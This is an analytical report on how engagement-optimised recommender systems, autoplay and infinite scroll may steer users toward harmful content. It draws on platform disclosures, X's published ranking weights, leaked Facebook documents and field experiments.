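# How recommender systems, autoplay and engagement optimisation guide users toward harmful content

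## Recommender systems, harmful content and the claim that one leads to the other

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees. Social media and video platforms hold far more material than anyone could look through, so the software chooses a little of it for each person, mostly by predicting from past behaviour what that person will watch, like or reply to. A platform usually runs several recommender systems at once. *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance* (Knott, Hannah and colleagues, 2021) describes separate systems for suggesting posts, suggesting people to befriend and placing advertisements. The debate about harmful content mainly concerns the systems that choose posts and videos.

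*Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube run from machines in Kyrgyzstan, lists four places where the site recommends videos: the home page, search results, the sidebar next to a playing video, and autoplay, which loads another video when one ends. TikTok relies mainly on the For You feed, a stream of full-screen short videos shown one at a time, where users spend more than 70 per cent of their time on TikTok.

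That last figure comes from an antitrust trial, which also produced unusually good evidence of how much the older social networks have changed. Facebook and Instagram once showed people mainly what their friends had posted. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) that, by January 2025, Americans spent only 17 per cent of their time on Facebook and 7 per cent of their time on Instagram viewing friends' content. They spent most of the rest watching short videos by strangers. Meta, which owns both apps, calls posts from accounts a user has friended or followed "connected" and everything else "unconnected". Its short videos, called Reels, are entirely unconnected. In the two years to January 2025, the share of time Americans spent on Reels more than doubled on Facebook and more than tripled on Instagram.

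The court attributed the change to smartphones, cheaper mobile data, better prediction, stale friend lists, competition from TikTok after its American launch in 2018, and a growing reluctance to post in public, which left fewer friends' posts to show. It also rejected the government's argument that the apps had got worse. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025), the move to strangers' videos was a response to what consumers preferred. This competition-law finding concerns what users in general choose, and does not settle how the same feeds affect a minority whom they serve badly.

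The change also matters for responsibility. A person who saw something vile in a feed of followed accounts could usually trace it to someone they had chosen to follow, whereas the platform's software selected the posts in a feed of strangers.

Engagement means recorded behaviour such as watching, liking, replying, sharing and returning. Platforms that are free to use and sell advertising have a reason to want more of it; Meta's advertising revenue reached $161 billion in 2024. An implicit signal is a preference that the system infers from behaviour, such as how long someone watched a video. An explicit signal is a preference that the user states, by answering a survey or tapping "not interested". Platforms may also use age, location and browsing on other websites, according to *Recommender Systems* (2026), a position paper from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner.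 Autoplay starts the next video without any action by the viewer. Infinite scroll keeps adding items as the user moves down the feed. TikTok's feed combines the two, according to *Recommended Content in TikTok*, Common Sense Media's advice for parents.

### What counts as harmful

Some harmful content is illegal, such as child sexual abuse material or terrorist propaganda, though the law differs between countries. Some is legal in many places but breaks a platform's own rules. TikTok, for example, removes videos that promote disordered eating, according to Grover and Wang, who run safety and content products at the company. Other content is legal and within the rules but still liable to hurt some of the people who watch it, often because they watch so much of it.

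A single video describing a strict diet will not harm most viewers. Several hundred in a row may harm a fifteen-year-old who already dislikes her body, yet a moderator who checked them one at a time would find nothing to remove. The eSafety Commissioner calls this cumulative harm, and notes that the individual items may or may not be harmful on their own.

The platforms accept the distinction. In *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations* (2021), TikTok named extreme dieting, sadness and breakups as subjects that may be "fine as a single video but problematic if viewed in clusters". In May 2024 its American policy director, Tara Wadhwa, said the company did not want users to meet weight-loss content "in sequential order, or repeatedly over and over again", as The Star reported in *TikTok attempts to rein in weight loss posts* (2024). YouTube has limited repeated recommendations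 of certain videos to teenagers since late 2023. The limits first covered three categories and now cover the six listed in *Building content recommendations to meet the unique needs of teens and pre-teens*, including videos that idealise certain body weights, videos that show teenagers being cruel, and videos that give bad financial advice. These statements show that the companies think the risk plausible enough to act on, but not how often it comes about or whether the limits work. TikTok did not specify in its 2021 post how many videos make a cluster, so its promise is hard for outsiders to check.

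Platforms also use the term "borderline content" for material that comes close to breaking a rule without doing so. They often leave it up and rank it lower. The dieting video isn't necessarily borderline, since it may not come close to breaking any rule. Its effect depends on the viewer and on what they watched before it, and software that scores items one by one has trouble accounting for either. According to the eSafety Commissioner, when people watch videos about recovering from an eating disorder, some platforms then recommend videos that document a relapse or promote the disorder. A few viewers may find even the relapse videos helpful.

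### The claim in six premises

Amnesty International, in *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), accused TikTok's feed of drawing French teenagers' accounts into depressive material after those accounts had signalled an interest in sadness. In a reply that Amnesty printed, TikTok called any suggestion that it knows and uses a person's emotional state "a mischaracterization of how our platform works". The two positions are partly compatible, because a system can fill a feed with sad videos by recording that the user watches them to the end, without detecting anyone's mood.

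Spelled out, the argument that recommender systems guide people towards harmful content has six premises, and the later sections test them:

1. Platforms rank feeds by predicted engagement, that is, by a score built from the likelihood that the user will watch, like, share and so on.
2. Some harmful material earns unusually high engagement.
3. Profiles, meaning the stored estimates of what each user will respond to, turn small signals into more of the same.
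4. The interface keeps the session going.
5. Users therefore see more harmful material than they otherwise would.
6. That exposure hurts some of them.

The first four premises describe how the systems work and how people pay attention, and all four could be true even if premise 5 were false. Moderators might catch the worst material before the software ranks it, or users might have found it anyway. The eSafety Commissioner grants that people who look for extreme views online can find them however a platform ranks its content, but says recommendations also bring such views to people who were not looking. *Evaluating recommender systems*, a study by Howard, Neudert, Gallacher and colleagues (2023) for the British regulator Ofcom, reports that some researchers go further and argue that the effect occurs mostly among users already inclined to seek out harmful content. Much of the dispute is about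 this point, because an outside observer may be unable to tell whether a feed is following a person's tastes or forming them.

Some versions of the claim do not require Premise 2. Videos about loneliness can crowd the feed of one teenager who lingers on them, even if they do not outperform the average video across the whole platform. Premise 3 would be enough for that. Premise 6 requires a different kind of evidence, because counting videos cannot show that anyone who watched them was harmed.

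Knott and colleagues thought in 2021 that theory, simulations and research on human biases made a *prima facie* case for concern. In the simulations, the system learns from what users do, which depends largely on what it has already shown them, so it can drift towards a narrow range of content. When they turned to studies of real platforms, they found very mixed results, with some studies reporting significant harmful effects, some small ones and some none. One reason may be that the question is too broad. Howard and colleagues would rather ask which design choices raise or lower the risk. They see little value in asking whether recommender systems as such cause harm, because no two are alike and their designers can change them. Their advice is sensible, and it means that we can infer little about TikTok in 2026 from a result for YouTube in 2019.

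### Four meanings of "guide"

People who say that a feed "guides" or "leads" users to harmful content may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A feed amplifies a kind of content when it shows more of it than a stated baseline would. Suppose 6% of the posts in a user's ranked feed are abusive, compared with 4% if the same user saw only posts from followed accounts, newest first. The ranked feed amplifies abuse relative to that baseline, though perhaps not relative to a different one. Unsought exposure can be identified without a baseline. For example, a thirteen-year-old who is shown a knife fight on a new account, before searching for or liking anything, has had unsought exposure to violence.

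With escalation, the recommendations become more extreme as the user follows them. A man watches a talk on immigration policy, then an angrier one, and some videos later a speaker is calling for the expulsion of an ethnic group. With repetition, the user keeps getting videos on the same theme. A girl pauses on a video about a breakup, and by the end of the week most of her feed is about heartbreak and loneliness, though none of the videos is sadder than the first.

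The popular term "rabbit hole" covers both escalation and repetition, which has caused much misunderstanding. Howard and colleagues use it to mean escalation, defining a rabbit hole as ever more extreme recommendations. The rabbit holes Amnesty International describes on TikTok are closer to repetition. A study that finds no escalation on YouTube therefore doesn't refute Amnesty's findings, and Amnesty's tests don't support the theory that YouTube gradually radicalises its viewers. The word "pathway" is also ambiguous. Howard and colleagues admit to using it vaguely on purpose, then list several ways to measure it, including the number of clicks between an ordinary video and a harmful one, and whether the system learns a preference for harmful content from a user who has shown one.

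### How outsiders study feeds

Platforms can see every recommendation they make, but outside researchers have to reconstruct what users saw, which they do in four main ways.

The most common method in recent audits is the sock-puppet account, an account or browser, often automated, that follows a script and records what the platform recommends. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) studied YouTube during the 2022 French presidential campaign, using three machines that ran 180 sessions a day from 17 January to 10 April. Each session began in a browser without cookies, opened the national news section, and let autoplay run through four more videos. Because the bot did not click, scroll or search while autoplay ran, the more than 12,000 sessions isolate the platform's default path. Other audits give the puppets a history first. In *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web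 Tracking on YouTube* (2026), each puppet starts with a fresh browser profile, watches a sports video, visits 20 news articles of one political or misinformation type, and then collects the recommendations on YouTube's home page. Any difference in recommendations between the groups of puppets should come from the articles.

The method's strength is that researchers control what the "user" does, but real people, unlike scripts, get bored, skip, search and come back the next day in a different mood. Howard and colleagues judge sock puppets most useful for the first 10 to 20 interactions on a new account, and less and less valid as the simulated history gets longer. Some researchers now use a language model to control the puppet. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), the model acts out personas drawn from survey data, and the researchers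 compare each persona with itself under different conditions, so that the model's quirks should cancel out. This helps with the comparison but can't guarantee that the persona scrolls as a person would.

In browsing panels, volunteers install software that logs what they visit, so researchers can observe people's real choices, sometimes over months. But researchers cannot easily tell from the logs why people made those choices. If a panel member watches ten conspiracy videos, the recommendations may have led them there, or they may have gone looking for the videos themselves. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 articles in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* and note that observational studies in general struggle to establish cause, however large the dataset.

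Donated data come from users who give researchers the records of their own activity on a platform. These records can capture use inside a phone app, which a browser log would miss. But people willing to share their full viewing history may differ from those who are not, perhaps most of all in what they have been watching.

Only field experiments test causation directly. Researchers randomly assign real users to different feeds and compare what follows. Outside researchers usually do this by reranking, or reordering an existing feed by a different rule, often through a browser extension. The main strength of this method is that random assignment should give the groups the same tastes at the start. Its weakness, as Pappalardo and colleagues explain, is that users affect one another. Someone in the control group still sees what friends in the treated group decided to share, which blurs the difference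 between the groups. Extensions also reach only people who agree to install them.

The platforms routinely run cleaner experiments. In an A/B test, a company gives two groups of users different versions of the system and measures the difference. When Howard and colleagues scored evaluation methods, this one provided the most insight for the resources it needs. Outsiders cannot run such a test without the company's help. Knott and colleagues complained in 2021 that none of the external methods properly tested causal claims, and urged governments to ask the companies to measure harm with the tools they already used to measure engagement. Browser experiments partly address that complaint. Howard and colleagues also estimate that the academic literature may trail the platforms' own findings by two to five years.

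Whichever method they use, researchers must also decide which items are harmful. Anything that appears in a feed has already passed the platform's filters, so to find rule-breaking material there, researchers need either a better detector than the platform's or human judges, who often disagree. A better detector is not enough for content that is permitted but harmful, because the harm does not come from any single video. Someone has to look at the whole sequence and at who was watching.

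## How a feed is ranked for engagement

The first of the six premises is that platforms rank feeds by predicted engagement. Outsiders can check this premise best on X, formerly Twitter. X published part of its ranking code in March 2023, updated it in September 2025 and began publishing a rewritten version in January 2026. Other companies have disclosed less, and the most revealing evidence about Facebook comes from internal documents that reached the press.

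### From a few thousand posts to a few dozen

Platforms hold too many posts to score them all each time someone opens the app, so the software first gathers candidates. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced a post through the September 2025 code and found that this stage collects about 1,700 posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from about 35 sources that use models of the user's interests and past interactions to find posts from other accounts. The system can rank only the posts collected at this stage, so the choice of sources limits what it can recommend.

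A model then predicts what this user would do with each candidate. The default model in the 2025 code estimated the probability of 15 actions. By August 2026 there were about sixty predictions, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted walk-through of the newer code. They cover liking, replying, copying the link and following the author, as well as tapping "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. A few are quantities, such as how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post. The model bases its estimates partly on the user's profile. The system combines the predictions into one score per post and sorts the posts by it.

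Further rules then adjust the order. In X's August 2026 code, one rule stops a busy account from filling the feed by lowering the scores of its repeat posts. An author's second post in the same batch keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and the third keeps 43.75 per cent, down to a floor of 25 per cent. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score. Another rule holds back posts that closely resemble one another among roughly the top 150. The system selects 50 posts, checks whether X's visibility rules allow each of them, and shows 35. Twenty-six of the checks apply only to posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so X may show a post to the author's followers and withhold it from everyone else.

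All these variety rules work on one batch of posts at a time. The walk-through describes none that counts how many posts on a theme the user has already seen that week, which is what matters for repetition.

Finally, the platform logs what the user did with the posts it showed, and its engineers use these records to retrain the model. If people replied to a certain kind of post, the next version will predict more replies to that kind. The log contains no reactions to posts that nobody saw. X partly corrects for this by moving one little-seen post from a small account up to about fifteenth place in the feed.

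### The score

The formula at the centre of this process is short:

score = sum over actions of (weight × predicted probability)

The probabilities are forecasts and may be wrong. Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the company sets the weights by judging how much each action should count. It can change a weight in an afternoon without retraining any model.

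Suppose a feed has two posts to rank and counts only likes and replies. Post A is a pleasant photograph, and post B is a taunt about a local quarrel.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a like weighs 1 and a reply 10 | Score if a like weighs 1 and a reply 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.105 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.08 |

With the first pair of weights, A (the photograph) scores 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20 and B (the taunt) scores 1 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.06 = 0.65, so the taunt ranks first. When the company cuts the reply weight to 0.5 for the same posts and the same user, A scores 0.105 and B scores 0.08, so the photograph ranks first. The order changes when a reply weighs the same as a like.

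B can rank highly without anyone intending it, through the combined effect of the reply weight and the model's prediction. The engineers may have chosen a reply weight of 10 because they wanted people to talk to one another. The model has learned that this user tends to reply to posts like B, perhaps because taunts provoke people into answering, and it can learn this without recognising a taunt as such.

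In X's August 2026 code, a like weighs 0.5 and a report −234. These published weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will like or report the post, not the number of likes and reports it has already received. People often miss this distinction, and a false claim went round that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are very rare, so a report needs a large weight to affect the score at all. Similarly, a reply weight ten times the like weight does not show that the company values a reply ten times as much, because part of the difference makes up for how seldom people reply.

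### YouTube's watch time and Facebook's points

YouTube once favoured videos that attracted clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it began to favour watch time instead, so a video gained little from a viewer who left after a few seconds. Covington, Adams and Sargin, three engineers at Google, described the system in a 2016 paper. One neural network narrowed millions of videos down to a few hundred, and a second ranked those by how long the user was expected to watch. The paper is still a standard reference. *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds* (Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak, 2026) cites it for the claim that most platforms use recommendations to maximise engagement. But the 2016 paper describes a system that is now ten years old, so it is weak evidence of what YouTube optimises today.

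Facebook no longer uses its best-known formula either, but it is the most instructive case because the company's own staff studied its effects. In January 2018 the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, between friends and family. The stated reason was research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for people than contact with others. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), published in The Wall Street Journal, reported a second reason from internal documents. Likes, comments and reshares had fallen through 2017, and the company feared that people would eventually leave.

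Under Facebook's point system, a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The values drew on a Facebook survey of more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, according to an internal document that the broadcaster KEYT described. Nieman Lab (2021) explained that reactions earned more than likes because choosing an emoji took an extra step, which the company read as a sign of a stronger emotional impression.

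The change partly achieved what the company wanted. Time on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. One memo noted that posts from close connections were more trustworthy and users found them more meaningful. But in repeated surveys by data scientists in the summer of 2018, many users said they thought their feeds had got worse. Researchers wrote in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

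Publishers and politicians complained too. Jonah Peretti, chief executive of BuzzFeed, told Facebook that the formula rewarded divisive posts and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. These people had lost traffic or had reason to blame someone else for their own tactics, so their accounts alone would prove little. Facebook's tests are better evidence. One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", raised a post if people further along a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on it or share it. When Facebook tested reducing that part for civic and health information, less false content spread, and it adopted the change in spring 2020.

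Facebook probably didn't intend the harm at the start, but by 2020 it knew enough that keeping the formula was a decision. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, proposed to Zuckerberg that the fix be extended to more subjects. She said he was open to testing it, but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Lars Backstrom, an engineering vice-president, told the Journal that people will exploit any system that optimises for something, and that Facebook had a team to find and limit the damage. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

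At least one fix did not reduce engagement. Machine Learning Times' *Five Points for Anger, One for a ‘Like’*, an extract from a Washington Post investigation, reports that Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a blog post about the same investigation, reports that Facebook later cut the weight of the angry reaction from five likes to zero, with no effect on engagement.

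### X's published weights, 2023 to 2026

The ranking formula in the code Twitter published in 2023 gave a like a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. A reply that the post's author answered added 75, and a report subtracted about 369, according to helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*. Jeff Allen, quoted in CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter’s Open Source Algorithm?*, saw at once that the formula was "very similar" to Facebook's.

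Outsiders could learn less about the company's priorities from the September 2025 release. It listed 30 weights, all set to a default of 0.0, and left out the values X actually used. Bekavac and Mayer could see which actions the system predicted, but not which ones raised a post's ranking. They found 13 places where the running code depended on something X had not released, including the ranking models.

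X filled part of that gap in August 2026 by publishing working weights. The weight was still 0.5 for a like, but only 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a post's link. Each second of viewing added 0.004. If the user and the author followed each other, a reply to an original post had a weight of 20 instead of 5, so the system now gives some preference to conversation between people who know each other. Facebook stated a similar goal in 2018.

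X keeps adjusting the weights, so any table of them may be out of date within weeks. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the commentator Peter Mick's AI-assisted reading of the newest release, from December 2026, puts a like at 0.708. The weight of a predicted tap on "not interested" was −43.2 in August and is now −55.72, with three other changes in between.

Post A would still rank below post B after the cut in the reply weight. With the 2023 weights, A scores 0.185 and B 0.835; with the August 2026 weights, A scores 0.10 and B 0.325. Li and Gao found much the same on a larger scale when they rebuilt the 2023 system and simulated it on posts about the 2024 American election. They labelled each post by the credibility of the websites it linked to. Swapping in the August 2026 weights left the order of posts almost unchanged and made no statistically significant difference to the gap in exposure between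 posts with low-credibility and high-credibility links.

In their data, among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33 per cent of the replies, reposts and quotes on low-credibility posts, compared with 46.4 per cent on high-credibility ones. People tended to pass on low-credibility posts without comment. Giving replies a high weight would therefore favour more reliable sources, whereas Facebook's staff had found that rewarding comments and reshares encouraged anger. A weight that reduces unreliable posts may increase angry ones, and vice versa.

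Li and Gao then tried 2,083 combinations of weights, and 74.3 per cent of them widened the gap in favour of low-credibility posts. They attribute this to adding the predictions together, because enough predicted likes and reposts can always make up for a lack of replies. A rule that scaled down the whole score unless the model predicted enough replies and quotes worked better, and cut the low-credibility share of exposure by about 8 per cent at the stricter settings. This was a simulation, and about 97 per cent of the posts in the data had no credibility label, so the effect's size on the real platform is uncertain. But the point about addition is sound and applies to any platform that uses such a sum.

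Publishing the weights does not make the feed fully open to inspection. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, researcher Gregor Wiedemann calls the rewritten code "less transparent than one might initially assume" because a large neural network now controls the selection. If that network overestimates how much people will engage with one sort of post, reading the weights won't reveal the error, because it is in the predicted probabilities.

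### Instagram and TikTok

Instagram uses the same kind of sum today. *Baseline and Incremental* (2026), a paper on ranking in Instagram's main feed, calls it a "value model". Some terms in the sum are probabilities, and others are predicted quantities, such as the time the user will spend on a post. Several stages of ranking use value models, and the last stage scores a few hundred candidates per request. One value model orders most of the feed, and another fills the top of a session.

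The paper also describes an unintended effect. Some people like almost everything they see, so the model predicts a high chance of a like on every candidate post. The like term then counts for more than it should in their feeds, regardless of what the post offers, which the paper treats as a bias to correct. The effective weight of an action therefore varies from user to user, even when the company sets one number for everyone.

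TikTok has disclosed much less. In December 2021 The New York Times described an internal document containing a simplified formula, which added up predicted likes, comments and playing time, each multiplied by a value. That formula may no longer be in use. *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026), written by TikTok engineers and unrelated to the platform X, presents a new way of finding candidate videos. In A/B tests on TikTok, the method raised engagement with the specialised content it was built to find by about 4.15 per cent, and general engagement by 0.011 per cent. The report cites these gains as its evidence of success, which shows that engagement matters to the people who build the system, though TikTok's final score may also include other things.

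### What surveys, demotions and filters can offset

Platforms' scores also include satisfaction surveys, penalties for low quality and safety filters, so the platforms object that "ranked by engagement" is a caricature. How much these terms can change the ranking depends on where they enter the calculation.

A platform can also add predicted satisfaction to the ranking score. *Bonsai* (2025), a paper on feeds that users design for themselves, explains that the platform asks some users whether a post was worth their time, then trains a model on their answers to predict how everyone else would answer. Suppose the model gives the photograph in post A a 0.5 chance of a "yes" and the taunt in post B a 0.3 chance. With the original weights of 1 and 10, A overtakes B only if the weight on a predicted "yes" is more than 2.25. With a smaller weight, B stays ahead, even though the company can truthfully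 say that it also ranks by satisfaction.

Negative feedback can be more powerful. With X's August 2026 weights, B leads A by 0.225, but that lead would disappear if the model predicted that this viewer was about half a percentage point more likely to tap "not interested" on B than on A. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* supports the high weight on negative feedback in the 2023 formula because it lets people improve their feeds by rejecting what they don't want. But the weight only helps if the model predicts that the viewer will reject the post. Someone who dislikes how a video affects them but still watches it to the end gives the system little reason to predict a rejection.

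Demotion lowers a post's score after the sum is calculated. Facebook cut the scores of posts it judged harmful by between 50 and 90 per cent, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents. A 50 per cent cut would take B from 0.65 to 0.325, still ahead of A's 0.20, while a 90 per cent cut would put it behind, at 0.065. Facebook's scores had no upper limit, so a post with an extremely high score could lose most of it and hardly move down the feed. Facebook multiplied the scores of live videos by up to 600, and lowered that limit to 60 after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Even with the lower limit, a live video with the full multiplier and a 90 per cent penalty would score six times as much as an ordinary post with the same predicted engagement.

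X is trying a more targeted approach, in which its AI system, Grok, labels posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X's description of the reply label, predicted replies will not count towards the post's score. Mick thinks this is probably live but could not confirm it, because one of the switches is missing from the public code. How well this works depends on how well Grok can tell bait from an honest question, which outsiders can't examine. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 code contained Grok's verdicts but no definitions of labels such as "spam" and "low quality".

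Filtering is the only one of these measures that engagement cannot outweigh, because the platform does not rank posts it has removed, but it has to find them first. Research cited by Li and colleagues found that more than 70 per cent of moderation decisions on YouTube and Pinterest come over 30 days after the content is created. By then, a popular post may have reached most of the people it will ever reach.

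Permitted but harmful content is even harder to deal with because filters don't apply to it. If the fifteen-year-old with the dieting videos watches one to the end, doesn't tap "not interested" and would say in a survey that it was worth her time, these signals all count in favour of showing her another. Demoting the video would require a classifier that recognises it as bad for her in particular, and the survey term may even raise its score. YouTube and TikTok have announced limits on repeated recommendations, which address this case more directly.

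## Why harmful material attracts engagement, and whether users want it

Ranking posts by predicted engagement favours harmful material only if people engage with it more than with other posts. There is fairly good evidence that they do so with rude, hateful and provocative posts, though the measured effects are modest. It is much harder to tell whether people want what they engage with, and the platforms' defence of their feeds depends largely on the answer.

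### What engagement leaves out

Drivers slow down to look at a crash, and a navigation app that treated slowing down as a sign of what they like would send them past more crashes. Slowing down is a form of engagement, which is different from enjoyment, considered preference and welfare. Enjoyment is pleasure felt at the time, and few of the drivers would report any. A considered preference is what someone would choose after thinking about it, and almost nobody would choose a route for its accidents. Welfare is how well a person's life goes, which people can misjudge even after careful thought.

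Whether users like or dislike what they engage with does not show whether it is harming them. Someone who replies in anger to a politician's post may hate doing so but still believe the next day that the post needed an answer. Someone who watches prank videos until two in the morning may enjoy each one and later regret spending the evening that way. The fifteen-year-old with the dieting videos may enjoy them, and still want them on reflection, while becoming ill.

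### The borderline-content curve

In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg published a note on how Facebook governed content, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted in *Letter from Facebook CEO regarding content governance & enforcement* (2018). According to the technology publisher Packt, he wrote that people left to themselves "engage disproportionately with more sensationalist and provocative content". He illustrated this with a curve in which engagement rises as a post approaches the line between what Facebook allows and what it prohibits, even though people do not like the content. Facebook's research suggested that this happens wherever the company draws the line, so a stricter rule would only move the peak. He called this an incentive problem, because people gain by posting close to the line. His remedy was to reduce a post's distribution more the closer it came to the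 line.

The statement deserves some weight, since Facebook had the data and little reason to publicise the problem. But it describes one company's platform in 2018. Li and colleagues cite later studies in which users engaged more with negative posts and with hatred of opposing groups, while people in surveys said they wanted less divisive and more accurate material. These studies support the general tendency, but comparing toxic posts with harmless ones does not test the curve itself. Researchers would have to measure engagement at several distances from a platform's line.

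In January 2025 Meta dropped certain restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender, as Hendrix reported in *Transcript* (2025). If the 2018 curve still holds, some posts that used to break the rules now fall just within them, where engagement is highest.

An average can also hide who is reacting. In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio built an economic model in which ranking amplifies misinformation and polarisation because people with extreme views engage much more than moderates. If that is right, a post can score highly because an active minority reacts to it, even when most people who see it scroll past.

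### Hiding toxic posts for six weeks

The most direct test of whether harmful material attracts engagement is a field experiment on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 people in July 2022, mostly through Twitter advertisements that did not mention toxicity. Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded what they did on a computer. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic posts, comments and replies from 391 randomly chosen participants, usually within half a second and without telling them. The other 351 saw their normal feeds.

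Software scored each text by the share of human raters likely to call it toxic, which means roughly that it is rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. The extension hid everything that scored above 0.3. This removed about 7 per cent of what the platforms tried to show and lowered the average toxicity of what people saw by 73 per cent. The definition ought to have favoured the opposite result, because it picks out comments that drive people away. Engagement nevertheless fell:

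| Change per day after hiding | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time | −1.3 minutes (9.2%) | no clear change | −0.6 minutes (6.8%) |
| Separate visits | no clear change | −1.4 | −0.9 |
| Advertisements offered | −2.3 (27%) | −0.6 (5.7%, weak evidence) | not measured |
| Clicks to open comments | −0.6 (24%) | −0.6 (13%) | not measured |

The researchers found no strong evidence that people liked, posted or reposted less. Toxic posts seem to increase viewing more than endorsement, so a ranking score that counts viewing time and clicks would help them more than one that counts only likes. Participants' own posts also became less toxic, by 30 per cent on Facebook and 25 per cent on Twitter relative to the average. Seeing hostile posts may therefore lead people to write some of the toxic posts that others later see.

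The overall effect was small, at 0.054 standard deviations on an index that combined the measures. It was significant only at the 10 per cent level when the researchers allowed for the similarity between one person's days. Another possible explanation is that removing any 7 per cent of a carefully optimised feed might reduce engagement. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues answer that an earlier experiment on Facebook cut the amount of like-minded content without changing the time people spent there, and that the mix of topics in their own participants' feeds hardly changed. This makes the explanation less likely, but a control group that had random harmless posts hidden would have tested it better.

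Their second experiment avoids the problem because it did not alter anyone's feed. They asked 4,120 American adults to transcribe posts that looked like Facebook posts. Some saw a sentence expressing hatred of a racial group, and others saw the same sentence with "Mondays" in place of the group. Other participants saw either a profane insult or a polite version of it. Participants could then click to read three comments, which took time and earned them nothing. Those who saw a toxic post were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click, compared with an average click rate of 34 per cent. The increase was 9.4 points for the hateful post. For the profane post it was 2.8 points, too small to distinguish from chance in the full sample.

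The researchers also asked how much money each participant would want for transcribing 100 similar posts. If clicking meant that people liked such posts, those who had seen the toxic versions should have asked for less. Those who had seen the hateful post asked for 62 cents more, on an average of about $13.60, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a pilot group or kept only people who had passed every comprehension check. Profanity made no difference to the amount. Participants rated the posts less entertaining when they included the hateful one (24 out of 100, against 35 for the Mondays version), but more entertaining when they included the profane one (39, against 34 for the polite version). The researchers interpret the clicks as curiosity, which is plausible, though they did not measure curiosity.

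Still, the hateful post fits the crash comparison well, because more people clicked on it but found it less entertaining. Some people evidently enjoy the profane insult, so "toxic" covers both material that people find unpleasant but keep looking at and material they find funny. Neither experiment tested videos about dieting or sadness, so the results may not apply to them.

### Replies and stated values on X

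If people react to things they object to, a system that learns from reactions could show them less of what they care about. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2026, tested this idea on X. The researchers recruited a nationally representative sample of 715 Americans who used X in September and October 2024. Participants described their values on a standard scale of 19 values, including caring, tradition and societal security. A browser extension collected their For You feed and the posts from accounts they followed, and a language model labelled the values that each post expressed.

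The researchers then looked at which of the followed accounts' posts the ranking favoured. For each person they compared the order of that person's values with the order of values in the posts, using a correlation that runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). The posts available from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well, at 0.302. The values that the ranking favoured ran slightly against them, at −0.150. The figures for each party, with those for participants' own likes, reposts and replies, were:

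| Match with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the ranking favoured | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People liked and reposted content that fitted their values, but replied to content that fitted them much less or not at all. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of their engagement, but Twitter's 2023 formula gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which Democrats reply to posts they object to, and the system learns this pattern and shows them more such posts.

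The first half of the finding has stronger support than the explanation. A replication again found the ranking misaligned for Democrats, at −0.199, though slightly aligned for Republicans, at 0.037. The data on personal engagement come from 149 participants and 961 actions, which would include only about 65 replies. The researchers say others still need to test the mechanism causally. Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, a news article about the study, overstates the results when it reports that users engage more with content they disagree with, because the figures for likes and reposts show the opposite.

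Epstein also told 404 Media, in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), that the party gap might arise because X carries more right-wing content. A mismatch of values is not in itself harmful. The ranking favoured posts expressing tradition, security and obedience to rules over posts expressing care for others, but seeing more of the former does not necessarily mean seeing anything dangerous.

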